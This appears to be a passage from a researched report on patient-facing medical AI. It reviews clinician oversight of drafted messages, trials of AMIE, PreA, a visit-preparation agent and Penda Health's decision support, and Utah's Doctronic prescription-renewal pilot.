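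A late-2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out, according to *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026). Ruth's case suggests how this could happen. The model's summary presents her pain as reflux, and a nurse who has seen several reflux cases that week is already inclined to agree. Their errors would cancel only if the nurse tended to err in a different direction from the model or had information the model lacked.

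Reviewers can also add errors. In the first example, if they introduced a serious mistake into 1% of the sound drafts, the share of messages with an error would rise from 3% to almost 4%.

### Delayed approval by a physician

Google has tested a system that gives the reviewer more than a finished reply. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a multi-agent version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One agent interviews the patient, lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them. A second agent screens each reply and rewrites it if it contains a diagnosis or a recommendation meant for that patient. When the interview ends, a third agent writes a structured note and drafts a message explaining the proposed diagnosis and plan.

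A primary care physician reads all this later, with the full transcript beside the note. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Until then, the patient receives no individual advice.

In a test of the design, actors played patients in 60 written scenarios and described their symptoms by text. For each scenario they messaged g-AMIE, a physician with a few years' experience, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had conducted the interview, and other doctors rated the results.

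| Outcome, as a share of scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewing physician's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

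G-AMIE did well as an interviewer, and its questions covered 64% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. But the reviewing physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 of the 60 scenarios and improved them in four. Raters judged the physician's final decision favourably in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and often objected to how the physician had edited the notes.

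Vedadi and colleagues suggest some explanations more favorable to the physicians. G-AMIE's notes were long, and many edits shortened them, for example by removing the reasoning behind a diagnosis. The raters may also have had a different idea of what the notes were for. In the team's reading of the cases, the physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, and so did better than Biro's doctors. The physicians had the transcript to check against, and the researchers had told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

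The comparison with human interviewers was not entirely fair, as the researchers acknowledge, because physicians are used to giving advice and had no training in interviewing by text without giving it. Google also tested its own system, with actors as the only patients. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text, but the consultation times came from an earlier study. In interviews, the reviewing physicians described the work as demanding and wanted to be able to contact the patient directly.

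That last request matters in Ruth's case because, in this design, a physician who doubted the summary would have to arrange another consultation to ask her about the stairs. The delay is also dangerous in an emergency. The researchers' definition of individual advice covers any intervention recommended for a particular patient, which seems to include telling Ruth to call an ambulance. A clinic that used the design with real patients would need an exception for emergencies, and the model would then be making the most urgent decisions by itself again.

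Faster review is possible but takes more staff. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. Alan assigns every conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can take over at any point. Alan also keeps high-risk conversations away from the chatbot, so Ruth might never have reached it.

### Who wrote the message?

At UC San Diego, replies that began as a model's drafts carried a notice by default, saying "Part of the message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. This partly provides the disclosure that 72% of adults in Pew's survey considered extremely or very important. But in a published example, the notice was already at the end of the model's draft before the doctor had edited it. If doctors behaved as they did in Biro's exercise, many patients would read that a doctor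 had edited a message when the doctor had sent the draft unchanged.

The notice also doesn't identify which part of the message came from the model. One UC San Diego draft included a promise, in the doctor's name, to review the patient's records before an appointment, and an offer to prescribe a higher dose of a drug. The doctor replaced the promise with the result of a review already done and questioned the dose, but kept the model's good wishes for a trip to Thailand. Few patients would mind that a model wrote the good wishes, but many would object to receiving a promise that no doctor had read.

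Pew asked people what they wanted to know, so its results don't show how a notice changes their trust. Some patients might discount sound advice once they learn that a model drafted it. Others might read more carefully and notice that the reply overlooks something they wrote, which would add a second check on the draft. The wording could affect how patients respond, since "Your doctor reviewed this" encourages them to rely on the doctor and "tell us if this misses anything" asks them to correct the message. A useful study would send the same replies with different notices and record whether patients followed urgent advice, whether they reported mistakes, and how much they liked the message.

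The scoping review found several studies in which models' replies were rated more empathetic than clinicians'. One UC San Diego doctor said that the empathetic tone "makes me feel better sending it". A patient who takes that tone as a sign of the doctor's personal attention may also assume that the doctor thought carefully about the advice.

### How far the oversight view can rely on review

The evidence weakens the claim that a clinician's approval makes a model's output safe. Doctors missed most of the planted errors, and their edited replies closely followed the drafts. Physicians in Lahore were misled by bad advice even after a course on AI. Yet policy increasingly depends on clinicians' approval. According to Seugling, Medicare guidance updated on 25 November 2026 allows AI to pull histories from patients' records, reconcile medication lists and draft prevention plans for annual wellness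 visits, with a clinician reviewing each one.

Review still helps, because even a reviewer who misses 60% of serious errors catches 40%, and a consumer chatbot has no reviewer at all. In a TechTarget article, Danielle Bitterman, the senior researcher on Chen's study, described a human in the loop as an essential safety step that "isn't a single solution". She also called for monitoring the models' output and training the clinicians who supervise it.

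The studies also suggest how clinics could make review more effective. A nurse could record how urgent a message seems before she opens the draft, so that she can compare the draft with her own judgement. Clinics could limit drafts to paperwork and other routine requests, and leave new symptoms to a person who can telephone the patient. They could also plant errors in a small share of drafts, as Biro did, and stop those drafts before they reached patients. A clinic could then measure how many errors its staff miss, which it needs to know before treating their approval as a safeguard.

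The AMA wants autonomous tools to come with auditable safety data. The same requirement should apply to a tool and its reviewers together, because a hospital can't know what its patients will receive if it only tests the model or only counts how many drafts its doctors approve.

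## Are patients better off? Trials in real care

A hospital that tests its drafting tool and its reviewers together can learn how many errors reach patients, but not whether those patients recover sooner, because many errors do no harm and correct advice doesn't always help. To find that out, researchers have to try the software on people who need care and then follow them. Four studies published in 2026 did at least part of this.

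The trials measured safety, patient experience, efficiency and health. A conversation is safe if the model writes nothing dangerous and doesn't distress the patient. Patient experience covers what people thought of the tool and how prepared they felt. Efficiency mostly means staff time, and health means whether people recovered, got worse or died. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The assistant that interviewed Ruth on Monday invented nothing, and it may have been polite and saved her doctor a few minutes on Tuesday, but she still lost a day and a half.

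Health is the hardest of these outcomes to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to a model and outcomes that matter more to patients. For example, it is easier to show that a model shortened an appointment than that it affected whether a patient died, because a death can have many other causes.

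### A physician behind every chat

Google tested g-AMIE on actors, but AMIE has also interviewed real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment wrote to AMIE from a computer up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the complaint, summarised the case, invited corrections, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

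A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. The supervising physicians had instructions to stop a chat if someone seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, if the AI caused significant distress, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They stopped none of the 100 completed chats.

Supervisors did speak up in three chats. One asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. Google's Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal publication on 8 October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the journal version covers the 98 people who also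 attended their appointment. It again lists no stopped chats, but supervisors corrected or added to as many as six and noted one made-up statement. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) calls the additions frequent, though six in 98 is about 6%.

The two remarks about emergencies matter more than the wrong date, because without a supervisor nobody would have asked the extra questions or explained when to go to hospital. The study therefore supports the safety of AMIE with a physician watching, which costs much more than AMIE alone.

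Even for the supervised service, 100 chats are too few to rule out rare harms. As with Therabot's trial, if no serious events occur in n chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 chats. The practice had 1,452 urgent visits during the study. If AMIE had interviewed a similar patient before each one, a 3% rate would have meant about 43 chats that a physician needed to stop. The true rate may be far lower, but ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats without a stop. The researchers also replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats, so the upper bound for either model alone is about 6%.

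This calculation assumes that the supervisors noticed every dangerous chat. If they noticed only a share s, the bound becomes roughly 3/(sn), so if they missed half, the rate across 100 chats could be as high as about 6%. Most of Biro's doctors missed each planted error in the drafted replies. AMIE's supervisors had an easier task, with one conversation to follow and nothing else to do, but nobody planted errors to test them.

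The bound also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, so the study hardly tested the error that harmed Ruth. It excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, or had only a phone. Two people had to leave partway through because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health problem that was not the recorded reason for their appointment. This suggests that a chat can bring out problems that were not recorded at booking.

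AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients. Campbell (2026) wrote in *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk* that the AI got the diagnosis right 90% of the time. That is too generous, because its first choice was right for only 55 patients (56%). The final diagnosis was also an imperfect standard, since no test had confirmed it in 52 cases. AMIE did somewhat better in these cases, perhaps because undramatic illnesses are easier to guess, or because some doctors adopted a diagnosis from the list AMIE had sent them.

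Physicians compared AMIE's treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened if patients had followed AMIE's plans, because the patients never saw them.

Patients were satisfied with the chats and became more favourable towards AI afterwards. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. But in another 16 of the 60 post-visit surveys, doctors said they had no chance to read anything before the appointment. A clinic can't rely on a doctor to catch AMIE's mistakes if the doctor sees the transcript too late. The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether any patient was better off than with an ordinary appointment.

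### Shorter consultations in China

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a comparison group to test a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients go straight to a specialist without seeing a family doctor. PreA runs on GPT-4o mini and does some of the family doctor's work. It takes the patient's history, proposes one to three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, suggests tests, and sends the specialist a report.

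The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist as usual. They analysed 2,069 patients, who saw 111 specialists in 24 fields. Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it, a reduction of 28.7%. On five-point scales, patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without it, and specialists rated coordination of care at 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without it.

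Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, considers this one of the more rigorous trials of its kind, but doubts some of the conclusions. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and people often rate something new and attentive more highly. Specialists could also tell, because a control patient's report contained only age and sex, and almost any report would seem useful next to that. The coordination score therefore shows that specialists prefer a history to no history, but doesn't show whether PreA's histories were accurate.

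Tao and colleagues describe the rise from 1.73 to 3.69 as a 113% increase, but that percentage depends on the scale starting at 1. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4, the scores would be 0.73 and 2.69, and the increase would be 268%. The change of about two points is a better summary because it is the same on both scales.

Consultation time is the most reliable of the three results because it came from electronic records. PreA saved each specialist about 76 seconds per patient, but the researchers did not count the time patients spent writing to it. In a crowded hospital, the specialists' time saved may be worth the patients' extra time. Specialists who took part saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for matched colleagues who did not, and patients waited no longer, although the researchers had not chosen those specialists at random. But a patient like Ruth could be worse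 off, because a specialist with three minutes and a tidy report about reflux has less reason to ask about the stairs.

Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists had copied the reports. They were reassured that a program could barely identify from the specialists' notes which patients had used PreA. Basu replies that it would be better to record directly when specialists accepted, changed or rejected the chatbot's diagnoses. Reports and notes explicitly contradicted each other in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, but the notes were often missing, and the trial doesn't establish whether the report or the note was right.

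Specialists also saw patients both with and without reports, so working with PreA may have changed how they treated the control group. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment that gave some outpatients access to a chatbot, can detect such an effect. It compares patients with and without access who saw the same doctors, and includes a third group whose doctors saw no patients with access.

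Patients who used PreA alone did about as well as those who had help from staff, and Tao and colleagues conclude that it can operate autonomously. That is fair if "autonomously" means that patients can complete the interview without help. But every patient then saw a specialist, so the trial didn't test what happens when patients rely on the chatbot's diagnosis alone. It also didn't measure diagnostic accuracy against an independent standard, repeat visits, the time to a correct diagnosis, or adverse events.

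Basu also worries that poorer patients could end up dealing mainly with software while richer ones still get time with a doctor, because hospitals with the fewest doctors have the most reason to adopt such tools. In the trial, higher-income patients reported no significant gain in how attentive the specialist seemed. Tencent's WeChat AI supplied computing power and technical support, and the developers have been discussing commercial licences for PreA.

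### Patients who felt better prepared

AMIE and PreA were both part of a clinic's own process, but a consumer app could help people prepare for a visit without the clinic's involvement. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested this in the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026. Their agent asks about the appointment and the patient's symptoms, explains what is likely to happen, suggests questions for the clinician, and writes a summary.

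The control group also had a chatbot. Both groups' chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their hidden instructions. The instructions told the control chatbot to answer health questions, avoid medical advice and keep a summary, but did not explain how to prepare someone for a visit. The trial therefore shows the effect of better instructions. It doesn't compare a chatbot with a list of questions on paper, a web search or no preparation.

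The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 adults. In surveys afterward, the agent's users said they felt prepared in 73.8% of answers, compared with 57.0% in the control group. They said they were confident they knew what to ask in 81.4% of answers, compared with 67.1%, and satisfied in 74.0%, compared with 62.0%. Three doctors reviewed 272 of the completed conversations. They rated 67.2% of the agent's conversations as comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the control chatbot's, and found the two similarly safe.

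The researchers randomly assigned 5,960 adults, but only 1,656 started a conversation. They then removed conversations that were empty, not about health, started from the wrong part of the app, or held by ineligible people. These exclusions removed 63% of the control chatbot's conversations and 54% of the agent's. Random assignment makes two groups similar at the start, but unequal losses can make them different again. For example, the agent might keep hesitant users by first asking about their appointment, while the control chatbot loses them. The people left in each group would then differ in more than the chatbot they used.

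Participants finished the preparation in 58% of the remaining conversations and answered the survey after 460 of them. Only 79 of those answers came from the control group, so the real difference in preparedness could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 29 percentage points. The doctors reviewed only completed conversations, so their review leaves out whatever made people give up.

Patients' and doctors' ratings of the same conversation were not significantly correlated. Tan and colleagues tested for a correlation stronger than 0.3, so there could still be a weak one. They suggest that patients and doctors judge different aspects of a conversation, and that both views are useful. A more worrying explanation is that patients can't easily tell good preparation from bad, which would fit the earlier evidence that laypeople struggle to judge medical answers. Someone in Ruth's position, for example,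 could have arrived on Tuesday with five well-phrased questions about reflux and felt well prepared.

It is still unknown whether the visits went better. Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had seen a doctor and used the suggested topics, but received follow-up surveys for only 95 conversations, 22 of them from the control group. The researchers, who all work for Google, suggest that future studies examine communication during the visit and clinical outcomes.

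### A trial that measured health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed patients long enough to see whether treatment had failed. The trial took place in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, provide much of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to use the clinics' record software with or without a language model. The model read the officer's notes and raised a red alert if it classified something in them as wrong or harmful.

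The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A panel of experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed, based on what happened in the next 14 days. Treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

Those raw rates slightly favour the control group, but the groups were not evenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the controls. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, they estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

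A real benefit of that size would be easy to miss. A trial would need about 10,800 patients per group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, according to the sample-size formula used above for drafted replies. It would need even more because each officer treats many patients. The model cost about four cents per patient. If it does prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, the model fees come to $8 per failure prevented, so a clinic might reasonably want the tool even though the trial hasn't proved that it works.

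Reviewers who read 2,000 sets of notes found that officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But the researchers found no difference in the prescribing of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Patients were equally satisfied, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Better notes may do little for patients, which is a reason to be cautious about PreA's well-rated reports.

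Officers also did not follow much of the advice. Experts judged 918 of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered their response justified in only 284. Biro's doctors, by contrast, accepted faulty drafts too readily. Effort may explain both results, since a doctor can send a draft with one click, while acting on an alert adds to a busy officer's work.

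Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, to the tool. If they were right, the same calculation as for AMIE puts the rate of serious harm from the tool below about one in 1,500. That bound is far lower than AMIE's, but patients never wrote to this tool. It advised clinicians, who had already examined and questioned the patient and could reject bad advice. The trial therefore can't show whether a chatbot would get the relevant symptoms from a patient at home, or whether the patient would act on its answer.

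### Blood pressure and other outcomes

*Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management* reviewed nine studies of patient-facing chatbots, five of which reported blood pressure. Patients in one programme were more likely than those in usual care to have their blood pressure under control after six months and after a year. Patients using two other chatbots did no better than the comparison groups. A fourth study found a small fall that could have been due to chance. The most dramatic result, a fall of 20 points, came from a study of one person.

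Knowledge and confidence seem easier to improve. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care* describes TensioBot, a rule-based chatbot tested in 112 adults. Its users knew more about blood pressure and kept better to a week of measurements, but their readings didn't match those of an automatic monitor any more closely. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* summarises a larger trial, in which Persell and colleagues randomly assigned 333 adults with uncontrolled blood pressure to a coaching app or a control group. After six months, the app's users were more confident about controlling their blood pressure, but their systolic pressure was only 2 points lower than the control group's, a difference that could be due to chance.

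Those two tools are much less capable than a current language model, so their results are weak evidence of what one could achieve. But newer trials often study outcomes other than health. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a chatbot meets the information needs of people with kidney disease. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with traditional teaching for people with osteoporosis.

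Therabot's trial is the main exception, because it measured symptoms, which are a large part of depression. Such trials are rare even in mental health. Suhas and colleagues cite a review in which only 16% of interventions using language-model chatbots had been rigorously tested to see whether they work.

### The people nobody has studied

Among the four main studies, the only one that measured health tested a tool that patients never used.

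| Study | Safety of the conversation | Patient experience | Efficiency | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues (AMIE) | Yes, without a comparison group | Yes, without a comparison group | Opinions only | No |
| Tao and colleagues (PreA) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tan and colleagues (visit preparation) | Yes, from completed chats | Yes | No | No |
| Agweyu and colleagues (Penda) | Only for advice to clinicians | Yes | Yes | Yes, for 14 days |

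The four studies also left out the people supporters of access are most concerned with, those who would otherwise get no care. Their patients were at a clinic, had an appointment or were preparing for one. The Oxford trial compared chatbots with whatever people would normally use at home, but its participants had hypothetical illnesses. We therefore don't know whether someone with a real symptom and no doctor ends up healthier with a chatbot than with a web search.

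A trial could test whether chatbots leave patients better off, even though researchers can't stop the control group from using ChatGPT. They could offer a health chatbot to a random half of an insurer's members, encourage them to use it, and compare hospital admissions and late diagnoses in everyone's records. Many people would ignore the offer. If only a share u use the chatbot because of the offer, the difference between the groups shrinks to u times the effect on those users, and the number of patients needed grows by a factor of about 1/u². In Google's visit-preparation trial, 28% of participants started a conversation. At that rate, a trial that would otherwise need 10,800 people per group would need about 140,000. A large insurer has enough members for that, and OpenAI has far more users.

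For now, these trials support the oversight view most, because AMIE and PreA both passed their patients on to a clinician. Still, no trial compared the same chatbot with and without that clinician, and some of AMIE's doctors had not read the transcript. The trials also give some support to the case for access, since patients liked the tools and the trials found no serious harm. But these tools were built for narrow tasks, so the evidence doesn't extend to a general chatbot that answers whatever people ask.

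The trials also support the testing view by showing that tests in real care are practical. Penda's trial enrolled more than 9,000 patients in 12 weeks and followed each for 14 days. Developers object that a model will be out of date before a trial's results appear, and Penda's appeared almost a year after the last patient enrolled. But most of that delay came after follow-up ended, and a regulator that wanted an answer sooner could ask for the results before a journal published them.

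## Should software act without a clinician? Utah's prescription renewals

AMIE and PreA passed every patient on to a doctor. Doctronic's chatbot in Utah can send a prescription to a pharmacy, and the state plans to reduce physicians' checks on its decisions in stages. The programme covers only medicines that patients have already been prescribed.

Utah law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend a rule for one company if the relevant regulator agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out a 12-month pilot. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, or against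 a physician merely for being the named prescriber.

The service opened in January 2026. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, said in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that he and his colleagues learned of it from the news. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and noted that the board's role was advisory. The two sides later formed a joint working group.

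The FDA oversees some medical software, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled no plan to intervene. Deseret News (2026) quoted an objection from Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, who regards the software as a medical device. Makers of medical devices must normally show that their products are safe and effective before wide use. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

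### One renewal, step by step

Suppose that Ruth lives in Utah and wants more of the blood-pressure tablets she stopped taking in the spring. The software can renew her prescription only if the drug is on a list of about 190, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances and injections. Renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days, and the software can't change the dose or start a new drug.

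Ruth creates a free account and proves her identity through an outside company. She must acknowledge a notice explaining that she is dealing with AI, how Doctronic will use her data, and where she can complain. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers. It then searches Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, for example, it refers her to a clinician licensed in Utah.

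The chatbot then asks how she takes the drug, what it is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, current symptoms, and any recent illnesses or laboratory tests. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If it finds no problem, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. It refers her to a physician if her case falls outside the guidelines, if the information conflicts, or if her condition may be getting worse. Ruth or her pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point. After a limited number of renewals, Ruth must see a clinician in person or by video.

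Surescripts should show that Ruth hasn't collected any tablets since the spring. That might count as conflicting information if she tells the chatbot she takes them every day, but the agreement doesn't mention gaps like this.

The agreement set out three phases of review. Physicians would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it did. From then on, they would check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since made the first phase stricter. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it moves to the second phase.

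This is a considerable improvement, because the original 250 patients might have included hundreds taking statins and only a few taking blood thinners. It is still a modest test, because even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 and missed none, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence.

Even in the last phase, every renewal will carry a physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the physician can approve a refill directly or through a protocol set for the software. Such a protocol closely resembles the standing instruction the AMA's policy might allow, except that the physician works for Doctronic and may never have treated the patient.

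### Missed doses and missing doctors

Doctronic mainly argues that people become ill because they run out of medicine. According to its proposal, which is part of the agreement, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and some rural counties have no providers. Patients may wait a long time or travel far for an appointment. The proposal also says that patients not taking their medicines as prescribed costs the US $100 billion to $300 billion a year.

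Matt Pavelle, one of the company's founders, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that this problem causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. That would be 37,500 deaths, but his 30% includes people who can't afford their drugs, and a faster renewal won't help them. It won't help Ruth either if she stopped her tablets because they made her dizzy. Faster renewals could probably prevent far fewer deaths than that, though perhaps still enough to justify the programme.

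The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, makes a stronger argument by comparing Doctronic with ordinary renewals. It notes that doctors covering for colleagues often approve requests from a queue with little individual review, although it concedes that precise national data are limited. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they can't see. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so requiring a full medical record first would exclude some of the people with the most to gain.

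Utah's office also values the pilot as an experiment. Its director, Zach Boyd, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that refills were interesting as a public health problem and as a way to use healthcare workers efficiently.

### What a pharmacy record leaves out

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) rejected the idea that renewals are routine. It wrote that at each renewal a clinician must reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Without this review, people could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

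Doctronic's questions cover much of that list, so the dispute is mostly over whether a patient's answers and a pharmacy record are enough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy itself gives good reasons to doubt that they are. A pharmacy record doesn't reliably show falling kidney function, a low blood pressure reading, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. It also wouldn't show that a patient taking an antidepressant had since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make some antidepressants risky. An emergency doctor who lacks the record can at least examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. The office accepts that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

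It nevertheless decided against requiring the full record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note why any patients decline. It argued that the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests. That argument is much weaker because the same memorandum proposed blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and for those taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel.

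The office's other proposals were more cautious. Before each refill, patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would also see a physician after about 90 days and twice a year after that. The office has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

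Another objection applies even when the software makes the right decision. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, and Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) warns that patients could lose this chance of preventive care. If Ruth had renewed her tablets by chatbot a month before her heart attack, a reviewing physician might well have approved the renewal, because she needed them. But at an appointment, a doctor could have measured her blood pressure and asked how she managed the stairs. The harm from losing that appointment depends on whether she would otherwise have gone, and many patients without a regular doctor would not have.

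The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, raised the issue of consent in a June letter to the board. It wants patients to understand the software's role in treatment decisions, its safeguards and its limits. Doctronic's patients must consent to take part, but the notices the agreement requires don't include how often the software makes mistakes or what a pharmacy record leaves out. Patients can therefore know they are dealing with AI and still overestimate how much information it has about them.

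### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

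| Software's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second did not approve | 2 |
| Refer | Physician agreed | 19 |
| Refer | Physician thought it overly cautious | 9 |

According to Fierce Healthcare, either the first or the second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second review could only raise this figure, because only disputed cases went to a second physician. The 91% figure is a better measure of how often one physician accepted the software's recommendation. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, add that physicians agreed with the software as often as with each other, which would be a fair standard if reviewers had judged the same cases independently.

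For both percentages, physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the software had gathered, so a fact that the patient left out could mislead them too. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. They may also have deferred to the software, as the doctors in Biro's study did to faulty drafts. The state has started an independent review, which could test for such deference by adding invented requests that the software should refuse.

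The American College of Physicians argued that agreement between software and clinicians can't establish safety on its own, and asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems, medication errors and wrongly approved refills. Doctronic's evidence before launch did not include this. Its proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewal requests, in which the software's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time.

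The published results also don't show what happened to patients afterwards. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk from the disagreements examined by then. Outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but its doctors follow up with patients only "as needed", so the company might never learn that a patient had fainted at home or gone to hospital.

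The office had no robust evidence of benefit either, because it had postponed most measures of patients' health until later phases. Penda's trial, by contrast, followed up its patients. Utah could learn something useful just by checking whether patients collect their next supply.

The state does not appear to have published later results. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the pilot continues only if the office decides to extend it.

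### Renewing a prescription and starting one

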